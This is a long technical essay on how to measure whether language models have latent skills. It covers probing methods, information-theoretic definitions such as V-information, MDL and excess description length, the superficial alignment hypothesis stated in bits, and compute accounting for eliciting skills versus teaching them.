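Activations generally preserve the input, so they also preserve everything that the input determines. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. Let S be a sentence, R its activations and T a label, such as the part of speech of one of its words. The mutual information I(T; S) is the number of bits that S reveals about T. Computing R from S cannot add information about T, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). If different sentences always produce different activations, S can in principle be reconstructed from R, so I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R). The two quantities are therefore equal, and the proof does not depend on what the model has learned.

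An unlimited probe could therefore compute any answer that the question determines. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encryption. An encrypted message and its public key determine the original text, although recovering it may take an infeasible amount of computation. If any probe is allowed, a model that copies the encrypted message into its activations counts as having latent knowledge of the original, and the ceiling claim is trivially true.

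Ordinary probes can succeed for a similar reason, even on untrained networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) trained linear probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of BERT, an early language model, and of 100 copies with random weights. The probe did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but the difference from the random copies was not statistically significant at any layer. Random layers scramble the words of a review without erasing them, and the words alone reveal much of the sentiment.

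The same comparison can also show that training added something. In a second experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The model's word embeddings, the vectors that enter its first layer, accounted for about 45% of the variation. Passing these embeddings through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The final trained layers did clearly better than the random ones, so the model had learned some geography beyond what its embeddings contained.

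### Limiting what the probe can contribute

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech. "Dog" might always count as a verb, for example. The language model cannot have learned these labels in pretraining, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the difference in accuracy:

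selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe on activations from ELMo, another early language model, correctly predicted 97.2% of the real part-of-speech labels and 71.2% of the random ones, for a selectivity of 26 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real labels but also 92.8% on the random ones. The network's high accuracy on the real labels is therefore much weaker evidence than the linear probe's that ELMo had organised words by part of speech.

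Researchers still use control tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examines probes that predict which activations from a chain of thought will lead to success when patched into the model. Activations from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. Shuffling the labels among activations from the same position controls for this. The real probes outperformed the shuffled controls by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

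Pimentel and colleagues object to choosing probes by selectivity. A lookup table that returns the label each word had in training does well on the control task, so selectivity penalises memorisation, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. They also argue that the best probe is the most accurate one, however complex. Mutual information is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label and H(T | R) the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. A probe's average error in bits is never below H(T | R), so a better probe gives a closer estimate. But by their own proof, a perfect estimate would only describe the relation between sentences and labels and would be the same for any model that preserves its input. They conclude that researchers should instead define how easy the information is to extract.

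Xu and colleagues offer such a definition. They fix a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes, and define the usable information, or V-information, as

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R).

Here H_V(T | R) is the lowest average value of −log f(T | R) that any predictor f in V achieves, and H_V(T) is the lowest value without access to R. Suppose the input is two random bits and the label says whether they differ. The input determines the label, so the mutual information is one bit. But a linear probe on the two bits can do no better than guessing, so the linear V-information is zero. If a layer of the model compares the bits and stores the result as a separate activation, the linear V-information rises to one bit. V-information can therefore measure computation that the model has done, which mutual information cannot.

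The choice of V still has to come from somewhere. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, avoid a strict limit on the probe by charging for its complexity. They imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the activations, and that the sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. In their online code, the sender transmits the labels in blocks, and after each block both sides train the same probe on everything sent so far. The total length is

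L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1),

where K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the size of the first block, and pᵢ is the probability that a probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the next one. For 1,000 yes-or-no labels, a first block of 100 costs 100 bits. If the probe then gives every correct label a probability of 90%, the other 900 cost only 137 bits. If the labels are random and the probe learns nothing, they cost 900.

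Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which charges for the probe's weights directly. With this code, they repeated Hewitt and Liang's comparison for the part-of-speech task:

| ELMo activations | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Length, real labels | Length, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 kilobits | 267 kilobits |
| First layer above them | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 kilobits | 470 kilobits |

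On the word embeddings, the probe was more accurate for the random labels but needed a much longer description. This measure still requires a random baseline. In another part-of-speech test, encoding the labels took 209 kilobits with ELMo's trained first layer and 273 with a random layer above the same embeddings, so training accounted for only a modest part of the compression.

### Searching for truth without labels

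A probe trained on labels learns from them what to look for. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns and colleagues tried to avoid this with contrast-consistent search. They paired each question once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and trained a probe to give the two versions probabilities p₊ and p₋ of being true. Training minimizes

(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)².

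The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small if the probe is confident about one of the answers. Neither term uses the correct answer. The hope was that few features other than truth would satisfy both conditions.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains the main weakness, which is that the method may find whichever suitable feature is most prominent in the activations. For example, if the prompt quotes somebody's opinion, agreement with that opinion also flips when "Yes" becomes "No", so a probe that reads agreement has as low a loss as one that reads truth. Without labels, consistency therefore does not show that a probe has found the model's knowledge.

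Researchers can test a probe on models designed to give wrong answers. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), Mallen and Belrose found that linear probes could recover correct answers from such "quirky" models even when their outputs were wrong. This shows that probing can work, but not how often ordinary models contain answers they fail to give.

### Facts that models recognise but rarely produce

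Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured this for facts. They define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well a score based on the model separates correct answers from wrong ones:

K = correctly ranked pairs / all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

A question with two correct and four wrong candidate answers has eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, so a score that ranks five of them correctly gives K = 0.625. Knowledge is hidden if a score based on activations gives a higher average K than any score based on the model's output probabilities.

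The researchers asked the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B about 1,700 questions each. The questions were about who a person's spouse is, who wrote a book, which label a musician records for and which company makes a product, all of which are hard to guess. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct one if it was missing, and had another language model mark each answer as right or wrong. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on 2,000 other questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer.

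The probe gave a higher K than every output-based score for all three models and all four kinds of fact. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best output-based score, but the difference was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. The best output-based score was usually the probability that the model, when asked, would call a proposed answer correct. Llama did well on this score, which means that much of what the probe read from its activations could also be obtained with a suitable prompt.

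For 56% of the questions, none of the model's 1,000 samples was correct. For 9% of all questions, the model never produced the correct answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one. The share was 7.2% when counting only the cases where the correct answer also had a probability below 1%. One question was which company made the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first.

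By the rule of three, 1,000 failures are compatible with a success probability of up to 0.3%, so some of these answers might appear within 10,000 samples. Some of the high rankings may also have a simpler explanation, which is that the probe learned to prefer the database's way of writing names. Every correct answer in its training data matched the database's wording, as do the added answers, while the wrong ones came from high-temperature sampling. Adding wrong names from the same database to the candidates would test this.

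Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples, which raised accuracy from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%. When they added the correct answers that were missing from the samples, accuracy rose to 32.0%. At least one of the original samples was correct for 44.3% of the questions. The models therefore appear to know more of these facts if one correct answer in 1,000 samples is enough than if the probe must pick out the correct answer, although some of the correct samples are probably guesses.

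Later work suggests that probes may detect something other than whether an answer is correct. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) finds that activations mainly indicate whether a model is recalling a stored association, even if the association leads to a false answer. Gekhman and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing answers to the same question. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests whether a model's own activations predict the correctness of its answers better than other models' activations do. If they do not, the probe may be detecting how hard the question is. The model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, but only when the researchers restricted the test to cases of disagreement.

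### From reading an answer to using it

Gekhman and colleagues had to supply the correct answer before the probe could identify it. Similarly, a person may recognise an author's name but be unable to recall it. If fine-tuning enabled the model to produce the answer unaided, it would have improved recall without adding the fact. Whether this counts as elicitation depends on whether the skill is defined as knowing the fact or answering the question.

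Being able to read information from a model's activations also does not show that the model uses it. Researchers test for use by changing the activations and observing the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example of how such a test can mislead. Two parts of a network, A and B, both copy an input bit, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Switching off A does not change the output, because B still carries the bit. But setting A to 1 when the input is 0 does change the output, which shows that the network uses A.

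Steering, an intervention of this kind, adds a vector to a model's activations to bring about a behaviour. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used it to test whether base models can already carry out the reasoning steps of thinking models, which are trained to think at length. They grouped the sentences in a thinking model's solutions into 5 to 15 categories by the model's activations on them. For each category, they trained a steering vector that made the base model's next token more like the thinking model's.

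They then ran both models side by side. Where the two agreed on the next token, the system wrote it. Where they disagreed, the thinking model's activations determined the category, and the base model chose the token after receiving the corresponding vector. The last column gives the share of the gap between the base and thinking models that this hybrid recovered on MATH500:

| Base model | Thinking model's training | Base | Hybrid | Thinking model | Gap recovered |
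|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

Across three mathematics benchmarks, the hybrids recovered an average of 76% of the gap for the four models trained with reinforcement learning. The paper gives 11% for the four distilled models, although its individual scores on the same benchmarks average only about 8%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps its base model can already carry out, whereas distillation teaches new ones. They acknowledge that the figure for distillation may also be low because they failed to find good vectors.

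Some of the recovered gap may have little to do with reasoning steps. Without steering, Qwen2.5-32B solved 69.5% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K, slightly fewer than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. This suggests that the prompt or answer format lowered the larger model's score. In other experiments, just starting the response with "Okay" greatly improved a base model's accuracy, so a fixed cue of this kind would be a useful baseline to compare steering against.

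### How much does the steering rule supply?

The hybrid's score is not a lower bound on the base model's own skill. The same is true when a trained model's tokens are inserted into a base model's answer, although here the thinking model supplies a category instead of a word. Venhoff and colleagues reply that the steering was too limited to convey the answers, because the hybrids for models trained with reinforcement learning steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens.

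The sparsity of the interventions does not rule out the possibility that the steering transmits answers. Suppose a solution has 500 tokens, and the thinking model triggers steering at 60 of them, choosing one of ten categories each time. The choice of categories can carry roughly 200 bits, and the choice of positions another 260. An answer that is a whole number from 0 to 999 takes only about 10 bits. The steering probably carries far less information than this maximum, because nobody designed it to transmit answers.

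The control experiments are more informative. For two of the models trained with reinforcement learning, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on two benchmarks. With randomly chosen categories, it recovered only 20% to 28%, and with random vectors the hybrid did worse than the base model. So the vectors have specific effects, and the thinking model's choices account for much of the gain. A stronger test of the base model would replace the thinking model with a small probe on the base model's activations. If that probe could choose the right moments and categories on new problems, much more of the skill would have to be in the base model.

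The vectors also contain trained information. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) describes earlier work in which trained steering vectors matched fully fine-tuned models. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up to 65,536 bits to store. Training such a vector is fine-tuning with few parameters, so it may succeed partly by teaching the model a skill as well as by eliciting one.

### Facts, judgements and long procedures

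The criterion works best for facts that nobody could infer from the question. The 2,000 training questions in *Inside-Out* do not reveal who wrote the books in the test questions. If a linear probe still picks out the right author, and the format of the name or other clues don't explain its success, that information must have come from the language model. An evaluator can make this test strict by using wrong candidates who share the right author's nationality, period and profession.

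For judgements, such as whether a review is positive or whether a person wrote a text, the input contains most of the evidence, and the probe may learn to make the judgement from its own training labels. High probe accuracy therefore shows latent skill only if the probe needs few labels and clearly outperforms the same probe on a network with random weights. A testable ceiling claim would specify in advance the type of probe, the number of labels and the required margin over the random network. A counterexample would be a judgement that the fine-tuned model makes reliably but that the specified probe cannot read from the base model's activations.

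The criterion works poorly for skills that take many steps. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier probes could use the activations before an answer to predict whether a model would get a trivia question right, but that this was harder for mathematics. A model that multiplies two ten-digit numbers by writing out the steps may have no trace of the product in its activations when it starts. If the skill counted as present only when a probe could read the product at that point, the base model would exceed its own ceiling as soon as it wrote out the calculation. Probing after the last step avoids this, but by then the text contains the result. A probe that tells correct proofs from incorrect ones can instead overstate the model's ability to find proofs, because it is applied to proofs that have already been written, and checking a proof is usually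 much easier than finding it.

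## How little information is enough to surface a skill?

Another way to define whether a model has a skill is by how much information someone must add before it performs well. If 500 bytes of instructions are enough to make a base model translate well from English into French, nearly all the French it needs must already be in its weights, because no dictionary fits into 500 bytes. Voita and Titov counted these bits for probes, and researchers have since counted them for prompts, training data and changes to the weights.

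### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne and colleagues define a task T by its possible inputs and outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs, and a rule for scoring each answer. In GSM8K, for example, the inputs are grade-school word problems, and an answer scores 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The score of a program is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at performance level δ is then

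C(T_δ) = the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ.

The conditional complexity C(T_δ | θ) has the same definition, except that the program can also read the model's weights θ, which don't count towards the program's length. The difference, C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ), is the information that the model contains about the task.

A model is (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if C(T_δ | θ) ≤ b, meaning that some program of at most b bits makes it score at least δ. Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the superficial alignment hypothesis as the claim that a pretrained model is (b, δ)-adaptable, with a small b and a high δ, to many complex tasks of practical interest. A task is complex if even the shortest program that performs it without the model is long. This condition excludes tasks such as adding two numbers, which takes one line of code.

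To measure lengths, they treat a Python interpreter as the machine, so standard software libraries cost nothing. They turn each kind of adaptation into a program:

- **Prompts:** The program contains a compressed prompt, which it places before every question.
- **Data subsets:** The program contains compressed training examples and fine-tunes the model on them before answering.
- **Adapters:** The program contains a small set of trained parameters, usually at 16 bits each, and adds them to the model.

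The compression uses the model's predictions. Encoding a token that the model assigns probability q takes −log₂ q bits, so text that the model predicts well takes very few bits. A hundred tokens with a probability of 50% each take 100 bits.

### What a few hundred bytes can do

With an empty prompt, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. Short programs raised these scores considerably, although the best scores sometimes required very long ones:

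| Model | Task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | GSM8K | 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes) | 67.6% |
| Olmo3-7B | Following verifiable instructions | 25 million bits (3 megabytes) | 68.5% |
| SmolLM3-3B | GSM8K | 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) | 58.4% |

In translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

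Much of such a program is ordinary code. The script that loads a prompt takes 3,704 bits. If the 4,358-bit program uses a prompt, as most of the shortest ones do, only 654 bits, or about 82 bytes, describe the task. That is too little to explain arithmetic and English word problems from scratch.

On GSM8K, the best score the same methods achieved on an Olmo3-7B with random weights was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% after pretraining. This is good evidence that the missing information came from pretraining and not from the programs or the free software libraries. The untrained model reached 26.6% on instruction following, probably because even meaningless text can obey a rule such as not using commas. The pretrained model reached 68.5%.

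The longest program in the table probably provides little information about SmolLM3. It is 50 billion bits long, which matches the size of the model's roughly 3 billion weights at 16 bits each, so it apparently contains a complete fine-tuned model. A much shorter program could contain the GSM8K training data, which compress to about 30 million bits, and repeat the training. It would produce the same weights and be more than a thousand times shorter.

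Vergara-Browne and colleagues also measured the released models after their developers post-trained them. SmolLM3's best GSM8K score rose to 82.8%, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little further improvement. The researchers describe this as post-training "collapsing" the complexity of strong performance. However, the post-training data included GSM8K's training questions, so the developers had already supplied much of the information that a program would otherwise need to contain.

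### Two critics of the hypothesis

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples. Performance in mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step question answering kept improving as a power law in the number of examples. They concluded that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification", because a model that already had these abilities should stop improving early.

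Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the answer depends on the target performance, δ. Suppose a model's error rate is 50% after ten examples and falls by a fifth with every tenfold increase. The model then reaches 60% accuracy with 100 examples but needs 10,000 to reach 74%, so adapting it to the first level takes far less information than adapting it to the second. In their experiments, Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program the size of a small image, but even their largest programs barely improved on that. The reply removes the contradiction but narrows the hypothesis, which no longer covers the last and often most valuable part of the improvement.

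Another objection comes from *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, which calls knowledge superficial if a model can acquire it by changing only its output layer. This layer converts the final activations into a score for each token. The researchers trained the output layer of a Llama 2 base model to imitate the predictions of the official chat version and left all other weights unchanged:

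| Model | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, new output layer | GSM8K, chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |

The new output layer eliminated toxic responses as completely as full post-training did, but it recovered only 53% and 62% of the gains in mathematics. In one example, the model with the new layer laid out a shopping problem step by step, as the chat version did, but then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694. The researchers conclude that reasoning needs more than superficial knowledge.

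Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to restrict superficial knowledge to what a linear output layer can use. When they applied output-layer training to Olmo3-7B, it produced neither short programs nor high accuracy. A new output layer for Llama-2-7B has about 131 million weights and takes 2.1 billion bits to store at 16 bits per weight, but it acts only after the model has finished its internal computation for a token. A prompt of a few hundred bits can influence that computation from the first layer on. The failure of output-layer training therefore shows where a change has to act, but not how much information the change needs.

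### Training a handful of parameters

Some researchers count trained parameters instead of bits. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap takes thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 1,600 bits, and a short random seed can specify which parameters were chosen.

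Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further with a method called TinyLoRA. Ordinary LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, adds the product of two thin trained matrices to a weight matrix W. TinyLoRA instead uses

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ,

where U, Σ and V come from W itself and the matrices Pᵢ are random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which many layers can share.

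Training 13 such numbers, or 26 bytes, with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's GSM8K accuracy from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues explain that a demonstration contains many details that don't matter for the task, and supervised training pushes the model to store them all. A reward carries at most one bit per answer, but that bit records only whether the answer was correct.

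Part of this gain may have little to do with reasoning. In other experiments in the same paper, the model scores 88.2% on GSM8K without further training, which suggests that the prompt or answer format lowered the 76% baseline. Harder tests give better evidence. Across six mathematics benchmarks, training 13 parameters raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion.

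Larger models needed fewer trained parameters, and Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models. Morris and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. They started from instruction-tuned models, so the skills may come partly from earlier post-training. One explanation they offer is that the update mainly trains the model to write longer solutions, which 208 bits could plausibly do.

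### Excess description length

The size of an update is only an upper limit on what the model learned, because most of the stored bits may be irrelevant. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how much generalizable information a model absorbs from its training data.

The calculation works like Voita and Titov's online code, but the language model itself replaces the probe and trains on each of the n answers as soon as the sender has transmitted it. The number of bits needed to send an answer equals the model's loss on it, so the total is the sum of ℓᵢ, the loss on example i just before training on it.

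After training, the model still needs an average of L bits for each new answer, where L is its loss on a separate test set, so n new answers would cost nL bits. The excess description length (EDL) is the difference:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nL.

For example, suppose two models train on the same four examples. Both begin with a loss of 4 bits and end with a test loss of 0.5 bits:

| | ℓ₁ | ℓ₂ | ℓ₃ | ℓ₄ | Sum | nL | EDL |
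|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 2 | 3.5 bits |
| Model B | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 8 bits |

The models score the same as each other both before and after training, but model A needed only one example to reach its final score. We would expect this if model A could already do the task and the example only showed which task to do.

EDL is almost zero if the labels are random. With four equally likely labels, a model that gives each the same probability has a loss of 2 bits per label, or 2n bits over n labels. The model may memorise the labels during training, but this doesn't lower the sum, which counts the loss on each label before the model trains on it. Memorised labels don't help with new questions either, so the test loss stays at 2 bits and the EDL is 2n − 2n = 0. It can be slightly positive if the model first has to learn which labels are allowed,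 and negative if memorisation makes the model overconfident on new questions.

A single example can provide many bits, even if its answer is just yes or no. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely rules, and only one of them gives "yes" for a certain question. A "yes" then identifies the rule, which provides 10 bits. But a yes-or-no label carries at most one bit on average, so Donoway and colleagues are wrong to suggest that a label with low entropy can be this informative on average. In this example the average is about 0.01 bits, because the answer is almost always "no".

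### Different signatures of elicitation and teaching

Donoway and colleagues expect that if training elicits a skill, the EDL per example will fall steadily as the dataset grows. Model A's EDL, for example, stays at 3.5 bits as more examples are added, so its average falls from 0.35 bits per example with ten examples to 0.035 with 100.

If training teaches a skill with many parts, the EDL per example can rise before it falls. Suppose a task consists of 100 unrelated facts, and learning a fact saves 10 bits on every later question about it. After ten random examples, the model still fails on about 90% of test questions, so its final loss is hardly lower than its losses during training, and the EDL is only about 0.5 bits per example. Under the formula of Donoway and colleagues, the EDL per example peaks at about 3 bits after 179 examples and falls to 1 bit after 1,000, when the model has seen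 nearly every fact many times.

*Bits That Count* (2026) reports that elicitation required orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. The experiments covered several model families and tasks, including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. In many cases, a few bits in a single example were enough for a model to reach a large share of its maximum performance.

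These signatures would prove little if researchers identified elicitation only by its low EDL. Donoway and colleagues describe a more convincing test, in which they first taught models a skill such as multiplication, so they knew the models had it. They then measured how much information the models needed to learn a related task. That amount fell by a factor of 10 to 100, and the task changed from a teaching pattern to an elicitation pattern.

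They also report when adapters begin to do worse than full fine-tuning. For elicitation this happens at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trained parameter, and for teaching above 1 bit. An adapter with a million parameters would therefore reach its limit at 10,000 to 100,000 bits for elicitation and at more than a million for teaching. They have no theoretical explanation for these values.

Several things can make these signatures misleading. A model that learns the answer format first can show falling EDL per example before it begins to learn the skill itself, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer. The signatures also depend on the training algorithm. With a tenth of the learning rate, model A might improve as slowly as model B and appear to need teaching. A new skill can also have a low EDL if it is rarely useful in the test data. A rule that saves 10 bits but applies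 to 1% of questions improves the average loss by only 0.1 bits.

### Short programs that are hard to find

A program's length doesn't measure the computation needed to find it. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) fine-tuned models by adding random noise to the weights of up to 5,000 copies, testing each copy on a small set of problems, and having the best 50 vote on answers to new problems. A random seed determines each copy's noise, so identifying one copy out of 5,000 takes about 12 bits and identifying a set of 50 takes about 400, but finding the best copies required running all 5,000.

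This method failed on models without pretraining, as the bit criterion would predict. It raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's score on GSM8K to 86.7%. Gan and Isola attribute 19.0 percentage points of that score to better formatting and 12.3 to problems the original model had answered incorrectly.

Even 400 bits may be far more than necessary. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) reports similar gains without changing any weights. On Countdown, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct scored 66.6% with greedy decoding and 91.7% with Gan and Isola's method. A vote over 50 ordinary samples, without any selection of good copies, reached 92.1%. Selection did help weaker models, but this stronger model could reach similar accuracy with almost none of the information in the chosen seeds.

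If one in 2ᵇ random changes produces the skill, specifying that change takes b bits, but finding it takes about 2ᵇ attempts. A 60-bit program could require about 10¹⁸ tests. A skill that takes few bits to surface may therefore still be out of practical reach because the search needs too much compute.

### Short programs that teach something new

A small amount of information can also be new to the model. A random six-digit code takes about 20 bits to specify, and being able to teach a model the code with so few bits doesn't show that the model already knew it.

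Short programs can even produce complicated skills from scratch. With only the rules and a few lines of code, a program can play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation of the game. It would never finish in practice, but the definition of task complexity doesn't limit running time. Perfect chess therefore has low complexity even without a model, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues' version of the hypothesis excludes it as too simple.

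The same problem affects reinforcement learning on computer-generated puzzles. Sun and colleagues' model solved none of its Manufactoria puzzles before training and all of them afterwards. A puzzle generator, a checker and the training code would fit into a program of perhaps tens of kilobytes, which could repeat the whole training run before answering the first test question. If b is that large, the base model counts as already having the skill, however long the training took. For such tasks, a base model meets the criterion for almost any skill that reinforcement learning could teach it.

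It works much better for knowledge that no short rule can generate, such as the vocabulary of a language, so the translation result is stronger evidence than a similar result for puzzles would be.

### What would refute a ceiling claim stated in bits?

Such a claim needs fixed values of b and δ. It is true if, whenever a post-trained model scores at least δ on a task, some program of at most b bits would have brought the base model to the same score. A counterexample is a task for which no such program exists.

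No general method can compute task complexity, just as none can compute Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given text. Any program researchers find gives an upper bound on task complexity, so finding a short one can support the claim, but failing to find one does not refute it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also concede that they cannot measure C(T_δ) without a model, so they don't know how much information a model contains about a task.

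With arbitrary facts, however, a ceiling can be refuted. Suppose that after pretraining, a researcher tosses a coin for each of 100,000 invented names and fine-tunes the model until it recalls every result. There are fewer than 2⁵⁰⁰⁰¹ programs of at most 50,000 bits, but 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of results. The chance that any of these programs gives the right list is below 2⁻⁴⁹⁹⁹⁹, so a ceiling of 50,000 bits would almost certainly be refuted. EDL, by contrast, would be close to zero for the same training, because the results don't help to predict tosses for new names.

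Few defenders of a ceiling deny that fine-tuning can add arbitrary facts. For reasoning skills, a refutation of the ceiling can only be provisional. Researchers would have to publish b, δ and the methods for finding programs in advance, then show that the post-trained model reaches δ and that none of these methods finds a program of b bits that also reaches it. The counterexample would fail if anyone later found such a program.

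There is no principled way to choose b, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues deliberately avoid naming a value. Useful values of b have an upper limit, because a supervised training run is a program about as long as its compressed data. For SmolLM3 and the GSM8K training data, any b well above 30 million bits makes the claim trivially true. For small b, the choice of machine matters, because changing the programming language or the free libraries shifts all complexities by at most a constant, but that constant could easily exceed 4,358 bits.

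A claim stated in terms of EDL is easier to test because researchers can compute EDL from the training losses and a test set. They could predict, for example, that a given model trained with a specified algorithm will reach 70% on a task with an EDL of at most 1,000 bits. A measured EDL of 50,000 bits would refute that prediction, although another algorithm might need fewer bits. So far, Donoway and colleagues have defined EDL only for supervised fine-tuning, but the main dispute about a ceiling on reasoning concerns reinforcement learning.

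## How much compute may it take to surface a skill?

Under a compute-bounded definition, a model has a skill if some procedure, such as sampling, prompt search or fine-tuning, brings it out with at most C arithmetic operations. This limit includes the compute used for searching, which a definition in bits leaves out. The amount of compute matters because, as Donoway and colleagues point out, a latent skill can look exactly like an absent one in a model's ordinary output, yet people with few resources may be able to surface it.

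### Sampling and training on one scale

For a model with P parameters, generating a token takes about 2P operations. Training on a token takes about 6P, because working out how to change the weights adds another 4P. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this gives:

| Activity | Operations |
|---|---|
| One sample of 4,000 tokens | 5.6 × 10¹³ |
| 1,024 samples of 4,000 tokens | 5.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ |

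Training on one token takes as much compute as sampling three, whatever the size of the model. The fine-tuning run in the table therefore takes as much compute as drawing 1,024 samples for each of about 73 problems. Sampling takes less compute than fine-tuning for ten problems, but nearly 14 times as much for 1,000, because each new problem needs its own samples. Anyone setting a compute budget should therefore state how many problems it has to cover.

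RLVR both generates responses and trains on them, so each response token takes about 8P of computation. In the 450-step experiment by Yue and colleagues, drawing 1,024 responses of average length to each of the 2,000 training problems would take about 11% more computation than the whole training run, which used about 460,000 responses. Crediting the base model with whatever it solves in 1,024 samples therefore allows it more computation than the training used.

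These formulas are approximations. They leave out the part of the attention calculation that grows with the length of the text, and real training runs often use more compute than the formulas give. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured about 8.3P operations per training token. The figure was that high mainly because they calculated some intermediate results twice to save memory.

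### Which costs to count

Published compute budgets often cover only the run that worked. For example, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) measured how quickly models learn medical text at the learning rate that needed the fewest steps. That is a sensible way to estimate the minimum compute, but someone who has to try ten learning rates may use ten times as much.

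Generating the training data can take more compute than training on it. Suppose a model solves 1% of problems and an evaluator wants to fine-tune it on its own correct solutions. The model must generate about 100 responses for each one the evaluator keeps, which takes 200P operations per token kept, compared with 6P for training on that token.

In distillation, the teacher accounts for the largest share of the compute and is easy to overlook. If a teacher with 70 billion parameters generates the 100 million tokens in the example above, generating them takes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, about three times as much as fine-tuning the student. Training the teacher on 15 trillion tokens would have taken another 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 1.5 million times as much as fine-tuning the student. Leaving out the teacher makes distillation look like elicitation that takes little compute, even when the student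 is learning something it could not have found by itself.

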